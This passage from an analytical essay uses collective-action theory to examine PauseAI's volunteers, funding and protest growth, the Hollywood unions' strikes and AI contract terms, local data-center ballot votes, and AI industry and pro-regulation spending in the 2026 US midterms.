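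The main reward is purposive (the satisfaction of serving a cause), but belief in the cause is a poor predictor of who takes part. Da Rui and Fournes cite Doug McAdam's 1986 study of Freedom Summer, the dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. All the applicants supported the cause, but those who went differed from those who withdrew more in their ties to other participants and their earlier organizing experience than in the strength of their conviction.

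Friendship is a selective incentive, because people who stay home miss out on it. Olson argued that a large organization can use social rewards if it is a federation of small groups, and PauseAI roughly fits that description. Its chapters run their own activities but must follow a common charter, and the global organization can withdraw their right to use the name.

Even so, the committed core is small. The UK is one of the movement's strongest countries, yet Miller (2026), who directs the chapter there, estimates in *One year of PauseAI UK* that about 100 volunteers would fairly reliably come to an event when asked, and that about 20 spent more than three hours a month on work behind the scenes. The number of Britons concerned about AI must be many thousands of times larger. Da Rui and Fournes blame a shortage of organizers more than a shortage of willing people, since about 200 people a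 month were applying to volunteer and some chapters could not absorb them. Both shortages can exist at once, because many people will fill in a form but few will become the organizers the others need.

### Money, and who declined to give it

PauseAI says it spent less than $600,000 from its founding to mid-2026, while building groups in more than 15 countries. That figure excludes Holly Elmore's PauseAI US, a separate organization. By mid-2026 PauseAI had a paid chief executive, directors for organizing and communications, and several country organizers. It needed $300,000 a year to survive, wanted $1 million to grow, and expected to run out of money in October 2026. Its French chapter had more than a hundred paying members and its own payroll. That is the closest PauseAI has come to the kind of dues-paying organization that Olson thought was so hard to create.

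The global organization covered the British chapter's full cost of about £100,000 a year, but could pay only until the end of June. Supporters were much more willing to march than to pay for the person who organized the march. After a public appeal, the first individual donations came to about £5,000.

PauseAI's total budget over three years was about 0.1% of what Coefficient Giving granted for AI work in 2024 and 2025. Elmore suspected that Coefficient was protecting Anthropic. A broader version of this suspicion is that large funders avoid pause campaigns to preserve their access to AI companies. Access has mattered to Coefficient, whose 2017 grant to OpenAI came with a board seat for Karnofsky.

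But PauseAI's budget is so small that most donors with no ties to AI companies must have passed it over too. This suggests broader doubts about mass protest. Da Rui and Fournes list several they had encountered: that public opinion has little influence over the decision, that a mass movement will drift or polarize, and that a pause is unachievable. FLI's campaigns also show that professionals calling for a halt to AI development can attract very large donations. Some funders probably refused partly to stay on good terms with the companies, but nobody has published evidence that this was the main reason.

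### Does attendance double every seven months?

Miller wrote in early 2026 that attendance at PauseAI UK's protests had doubled roughly every seven months. He told Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, that the first protest, in 2023, drew only two people, including him.

The largest protest at the time of Miller's claim was a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta on February 28, 2026. PauseAI (2026) announced a turnout of more than 300. In *Scream if you want to move slower!*, a reporter for Transformer estimated 300 people at the peak and cited a count of 500 over the whole day from the co-organizer Pull the Plug, a new group that campaigns on AI's current harms. Miller wrote that the two organizations had brought equal numbers. A commenter on his post therefore credited PauseAI with only 150, and estimated that its four protests since November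 2023 had drawn roughly 20, 20, 40 and 150 people. Miller replied that 150 was a bit low, since many marchers supported both groups, but accepted that nobody should treat seven months as exact.

A bigger protest has since provided a test. On November 21, 2026, about a thousand people marched to Downing Street with PauseAI UK, according to the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, gives the same figure. If attendance grows from A to B over m months, the doubling time is m/log₂(B/A). The answer depends heavily on which counts go in:

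| From | To | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (November 2023) | 150 (February 2026, PauseAI's share) | about 9½ months |
| 20 (November 2023) | 300 (February 2026, whole march) | about 7 months |
| 20 (November 2023) | 1,000 (November 2026) | about 6½ months |
| 300 (February 2026) | 1,000 (November 2026) | about 5 months |
| 500 (February 2026, all day) | 1,000 (November 2026) | about 9 months |

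Miller's figure has held up well as an average but is much less reliable as a law of growth. Turnout did not rise between the first two protests on the commenter's list, and Miller blamed a poor showing in February 2025 on having been too busy to organize it properly. The latest jump followed outside events. In September 2026, after news of AI agents hacking companies and warnings of a 10 percent chance of human extinction by 2030, tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days, according to Foot. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, the November march drew at most one person for every 20 who had signed up, though many may live far from London.

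Miller has described a future march of a million people that forces the prime minister to open treaty negotiations. If attendance doubled every seven months, it would grow from a thousand to a million in almost six years. He does not expect to reach a million through steady growth alone, since his scenario includes an AI disaster that frightens the public first.

### What protest can achieve

The effect of a protest is hard to measure because people march about issues that are already gaining attention. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), by Andreas Madestam and three other economists, addresses this problem by comparing places where it rained during the conservative Tea Party rallies of April 15, 2009 with places where it didn't. Rain kept people at home, and where it fell was unrelated to local politics. Where the weather was good, the movement later grew stronger, Republicans won more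 votes in the 2010 elections, and members of Congress voted more conservatively. Each additional protester brought in more than one additional vote. This undercuts the idea that one more participant makes no difference, although the Tea Party, unlike the AI safety movement, had a sympathetic major party to work through.

European campaigns against genetically modified (GM) food are a closer comparison, because they also took on rich companies over a new technology. Small stunts got heavy press coverage. British supermarkets dropped GM ingredients in 1998 and 1999, and the European Union approved no new GM crops from the late 1990s until 2004. But the campaigners had help that AI protesters mostly lack. The mad cow disease crisis had just destroyed public trust in food regulators, Green parties sat in several governments, and individual countries could ban a crop on their own. Shoppers also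 gave up almost nothing by avoiding GM food, whereas more than a billion people use AI. The campaigns succeeded without enormous crowds, but protest might not have been enough without the food scare and the political allies.

PauseAI's own record consists mostly of access to politicians. More than 60 British politicians signed its August 2025 letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking safety commitments. Google had not given the UK's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, but it did give the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro a couple of months after the letter. The pressure may have helped, or Google may have planned to give access anyway. Iqbal Mohamed, a member of Parliament, has tabled an amendment that PauseAI UK proposed. Miller's post presented a film screening in Parliament as informing members of both houses, but he later confirmed that two members of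 the Commons and one of the Lords attended.

The quickest way to get bigger crowds is to recruit people with other complaints about AI. A director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances. At the February march in London, Transformer's reporter met illustrators angry about AI companies copying their work and many people worried about how much water data centers use. PauseAI has since campaigned on jobs to introduce people to the subject, and da Rui and Fournes expect the movement to grow faster once people see their own interests at stake.

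Politicians may answer the other complaints and ignore the call for a pause. On October 20, 2026, Irreplaceable, a new American group founded by climate activists, civil rights leaders and labor unions, held a walkout across 50 cities and campuses to demand a freeze on AI development. About two dozen people stood outside OpenAI's San Francisco office, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). Some of their signs read "Water For People, Not Data Centers," a demand that a city could meet without slowing AI development.

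## Writers, actors, towns and AI companies: groups with large stakes

In 2023, Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike, partly over AI, and won written limits on how studios can use it. Their livelihoods were at stake, which helps explain why they gave up months of pay while PauseAI struggled to find organizers. But a large stake doesn't stop people from free riding. According to Screen Daily (2023), the Writers Guild of America (WGA), a pair of allied unions for film and television writers, had about 11,500 members and valued its new contract at $233 million a year, which is about $20,000 per member. A writer who secretly kept working would have gotten the raise anyway, plus several months' pay, and one strikebreaker among 11,500 would barely have helped the studios.

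The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, had a harder version of the problem. SAG-AFTRA (2023) expected its contract to bring in an extra $1.014 billion over less than three years. That averages about $6,300 for each of its 160,000 members, though people who rarely find acting work could expect much less.

### How the unions made a strike hold

Both unions already had an organization in place. The Screen Actors Guild, which later merged with a broadcasting union to form SAG-AFTRA, dated from 1933. The unions' contracts also expired on known dates, which gave members a natural time to act. Before SAG-AFTRA's strike authorization vote, volunteers made nearly 34,000 calls to fellow members, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Historic Dual Strike 2023* (2023). About 65,000 people voted, and 97.9 percent said yes. In the WGA's vote two months earlier, 97.85 percent voted yes.

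The unions also had a steady income. SAG-AFTRA's *Membership Costs* lists an initiation fee of up to $3,060, base dues of $241.32 a year, and work dues of 1.575 percent of covered earnings up to $1 million. Working actors can't easily avoid paying. According to Backstage's *The Basics of Joining SAG-AFTRA*, a performer who qualifies for membership can take union jobs for 30 days, sometimes 60, without joining, but becomes a "must-pay" with the next job after that. Under a union-security clause, a person can decline membership but still owes a fee, according to a SAG-AFTRA notice to fee payers. This is a version of the compulsory dues that Olson thought large unions depended on. Some states ban such clauses, but even there, SAG-AFTRA's *What Does Global Rule One Mean* states that the union's "Global Rule One" forbids members to work for any employer that has no agreement with it.

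Dues help a union organize a strike, but both unions relied on punishment to stop people from working during one. SAG-AFTRA warned that members who worked for a struck company could face discipline, and that it would not let non-members who did so join later. The second threat applied to ambitious beginners, who would otherwise have been the studios' most likely replacements. The entertainment site mxdwn reported that the WGA made the same threat. The WGA also forbade members to negotiate with struck companies or sell them scripts, according to ABC7's *Writers Guild issues strike rules as possible work stoppage looms*. WGA East's *Information for Non-MBA Members* extended the ban to members in broadcast news and nonfiction podcasts, whose own jobs the strike did not affect.

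The WGA West's board later voted to expel two writers and suspend a third over work they had allegedly done during the strike, and their appeals went to a vote of the members (TheWrap's *WGA Urges Members to Discipline 4 Writers for 2023 Strike Violations*). The small number of cases could mean that the rules worked or that the guild missed most violations.

Threats like these are effective only in a workforce with clear boundaries. Most well-paid film and television work comes from a small number of employers with union contracts, so losing access to it can end a career. PauseAI has no comparable penalty, because it cannot exclude people who don't contribute from the benefits of a safer world. The studios also could not shoot much scripted drama without these particular workers. SAG-AFTRA valued the work under its film and television contracts at $3.47 billion a year.

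The writers were on strike for 148 days from May 2. According to WGA (2023), the companies had refused to engage on most issues before the strike. The actors stopped work on July 14 and, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Voting Open*, were on strike for 118 days. The studios raised their offer for the actors' first wage increase from 5 to 7 percent.

Voting for a strike requires no sacrifice, but majorities of almost 98 percent suggest that most members wanted one and mainly needed the penalties to assure them that others would stay out too. Olson had noticed that workers who seldom attend union meetings still vote overwhelmingly to make membership compulsory.

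### What the contracts say about AI

AI is one of sixteen headings in the WGA's summary of its 2023 contract. Others cover wages, health insurance, bonuses for popular streaming shows and the minimum number of writers on a series. Members approved the contract by 8,435 votes to 90 (Stiehm and Cullen, 2023, *2023 MBA Ratified*).

The central AI rule is that software is not a writer, so nothing it generates counts as "literary material." WGA West's *Know Your Rights* explains that if a company gives a writer an unpublished AI-generated draft, the draft does not count against the writer's pay or credit. Without this rule, a studio could generate a poor first draft and pay a human the lower rate for rewriting it. Companies must also tell writers when material comes from AI, and they can't require writers to use it. The contract did not settle whether studios may train AI on members' scripts,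 but the WGA reserved the right to argue that they may not.

The actors' contract deals mainly with digital replicas, which are computer-generated copies of a performer's voice or likeness. Producers must get the performer's consent both to make a replica, with at least 48 hours' notice, and to use it. Employers who use a replica must pay for the time the performer would have worked in person, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA members easily ratify new contract after actors’ strike* (2023). The rule is weaker for "synthetic performers," AI-generated characters not based on any real person, because producers only have to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain. Some actors complained that the AI terms didn't go far enough, and 21.67 percent of voters rejected the contract, compared with 1 percent of writers. Turnout was 38.15 percent.

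Both unions agreed to new four-year contracts in 2026 without striking, the Miami Herald (2026) reported. The writers concentrated on their health fund and won a projected $280 million in new company contributions to it. According to the WGA's summary, they kept the 2023 AI rules and added a requirement that companies notify the guild when they license members' work to train commercial AI systems. The guild can then ask to discuss the license, including any payment to writers, but cannot veto it. The A.V. Club judged that licensing would become only "slightly more onerous" (*Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract*). Members approved the deal by 4,282 votes to 456, according to WGA East's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP* (2026). Little more than half as many people voted as in 2023.

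The actors gained more on AI. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists a minimum fee for producers who use a replica they did not create. Replicas made from ordinary footage, without a scan of the actor, now get the same protection as scanned ones. From July 2027, new productions will also need an actor's consent to dub a performance into another language with a replica.

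Many people expected the union to demand a "Tilly Tax," named after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. It would have removed any saving on wages by making producers pay as much for a synthetic performer as for a human one. Studio sources told TheWrap that this was a nonstarter (*SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*). The producers agreed instead that they did not intend to put a synthetic in a human role unless it brought "significant additional value," even compared with a replica of a real actor. The contract does not define the phrase. If a producer breaks the agreement, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages larger than the wage an actor would have earned. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month and thinks the delay and uncertainty will deter producers from using synthetics. Members approved the contract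 with 91.42 percent of the vote, on a turnout of 19.25 percent (*SAG-AFTRA Members ‘Overwhelmingly Approve’ 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Contract Agreement* (2026)).

Another new clause bars producers from using an actor's replica during a strike if that use requires consent and the actor could refuse to work. This protects the union's bargaining power as well as its members' likenesses, because a strike would hurt studios much less if they could finish films with replicas. Workers who can bargain over AI because their employers need them have good reason to do so early.

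None of these terms makes an AI catastrophe less likely, because they bind film and television companies rather than the developers of advanced models, and they don't address dangerous capabilities. SAG-AFTRA also lobbies for laws protecting people's likenesses, and the WGA West lobbies against the unauthorized use of writers' work by AI models. Olson would have called this by-product lobbying, because the people paying for it joined the unions in order to work. The by-product is small, since about 95 percent of SAG-AFTRA's spending went to representation, according to the notice to its fee payers.

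### Towns that vote on data centers

People who live near a proposed data center also have a concentrated interest, because they would put up with the noise and the demand for water and power while users everywhere got the benefits. A ballot measure makes it easy for them to act. A few organizers have to get it onto the ballot, but everyone else only has to vote on it, and they may be voting anyway. According to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local measures across ten states in November 2026, with Harwood, North Dakota, the only exception.

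Measures probably reached the ballot where opposition was already strong, so these results overstate how the average town would vote. A developer that loses in one town can try another. Unless very many towns refuse, the votes may affect where companies build data centers more than how many they build.

### Who paid for the 2026 midterms

Olson expected a few companies with large stakes to organize more easily than the public, and the midterms were a test of this. Most of the election money went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but can't give to candidates.

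Leading the Future, the largest pro-industry network, launched in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. By Gage's account, the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. A rival network, Public First, launched months later to push for stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

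An early snapshot of Transformer's campaign finance tracker showed the industry side outspending groups that favor regulation, $8.15 million to $3.56 million. By November 6, the groups favoring regulation had spent $44.4 million and the industry side had spent $27.9 million. The tracker draws on Federal Election Commission filings and updates every six hours, according to Transformer's *About This Tracker*.

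*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the network's nonprofit, on the condition that the money not go to elections. The $44.4 million should therefore not include that gift, although a gift for public education can free up other donors' money for campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million, and some of the company's researchers also gave to Public First's super PACs.

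Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, backed one of the other groups on the same side. Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street funded another. Guardrails Alliance, which aims to make AI money "politically toxic," drew on AI workers, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. Olson had tried to explain the professors' association's political weakness in 1965.

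Some totals for the pro-regulation side are higher. Axios reported $48 million in October, in *AI safety money floods into political races*, and Public First has put its own total at $63 million. The $44.4 million covers only reported spending for or against federal candidates. It leaves out nonprofits' issue advertising, state races and money still in the bank, some of which the higher figures probably include. Late spending can't explain why Axios's earlier figure is larger. Trackers also disagree about which committees to count. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites one that put both sides' combined spending at $79 million, about $7 million more than Transformer's total. Post-election reports, due on December 3, could change all of these numbers.

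The pro-regulation side outspent the industry on federal candidates, but perhaps not on politics as a whole. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million by April. The network finished the campaign with just over $20 million. Even if it accounted for all $27.9 million that the industry side spent on federal candidates, about $90 million remains. Some of the $140 million may have been pledges, and some probably went to state races or to the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's findings, reports that Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, a practice that a watchdog alleges breaks disclosure rules.

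### Why the industry held back

The industry chose not to spend more on candidates, though it could have. By late October, only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats, where it could earn the winner's goodwill but not change the result. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that AI companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout." In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

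Many of the ads didn't mention AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reviewed more than 300 video campaigns. One ad, from Leading the Future's Democratic arm, praised a Utah candidate who had "fought back against MAGA," while another AI-funded ad called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior." Avoiding the subject suggests that the industry had not persuaded voters of its case.

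The unspent $20 million may still have some influence. Leading the Future followed the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 strategy of building a huge fund and punishing candidates who favored regulation. A legislator who expects an expensive attack in 2028 may soften a bill now, and no tracker of election spending would record that.

### What the money bought

The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written an AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry helped defeat a prominent opponent without getting a friendlier replacement. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

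In November, Leading the Future lost all three of the competitive races it had chosen. The biggest was South Carolina's Senate race, where it spent $4.8 million on Republican Darline Graham, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline." Guardrails Alliance and another group, Tomorrow Together, targeted ten candidates between them, including Ohio senator Jon Husted, whom both targeted. All ten lost, but nine were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats.

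Public First's record is the best evidence that party mattered more than AI money, because the group backed candidates in both parties. Gage lists four Democrats it supported, all of whom won, and five Republicans, four of whom lost. If AI money had been decisive, more of the Republicans should have won, though the comparison is imperfect because the Democrats and Republicans ran in different districts.

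Public opinion about AI may have contributed to the Democratic wave. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But people tend to say yes when a pollster asks whether a prominent issue mattered, and the question combined electricity bills with every other worry about AI.

### Anthropic as patron and competitor

Anthropic can look like a patron paying for safety rules that would benefit everyone, or like a company buying rules that suit its business. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) takes the second view. It groups Anthropic with OpenAI and Andreessen as "Big AI," whose companies and leaders gave more than $180 million to political groups. David Sacks had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture a year earlier.

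It is hard to infer Anthropic's motives from the size of its gifts. The $40 million is about a hundredth of one percent of the company's February 2026 valuation, so even a tiny commercial advantage would repay it. Regulation could give Anthropic that advantage by burdening smaller rivals or by rewarding a company that already spends heavily on safety. Anthropic might then gain enough to pay for the campaign alone, as the largest member of a privileged group, and the rest of the public would free ride on its spending.

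But rules for the most advanced developers would also restrict Anthropic, and its commercial interest cannot explain every donation to its side. Some OpenAI employees donated to a group opposing the network that their company's president had helped fund. Like many signers of the AI employees' letter that summer, they supported limits that could reduce the value of their own shares.

A good safety rule would benefit the public whatever Anthropic's reasons for supporting it. Those reasons matter more when a rule would protect the public but cost Anthropic more than its competitors, because a company acting mainly for commercial advantage would then have reason to oppose it.
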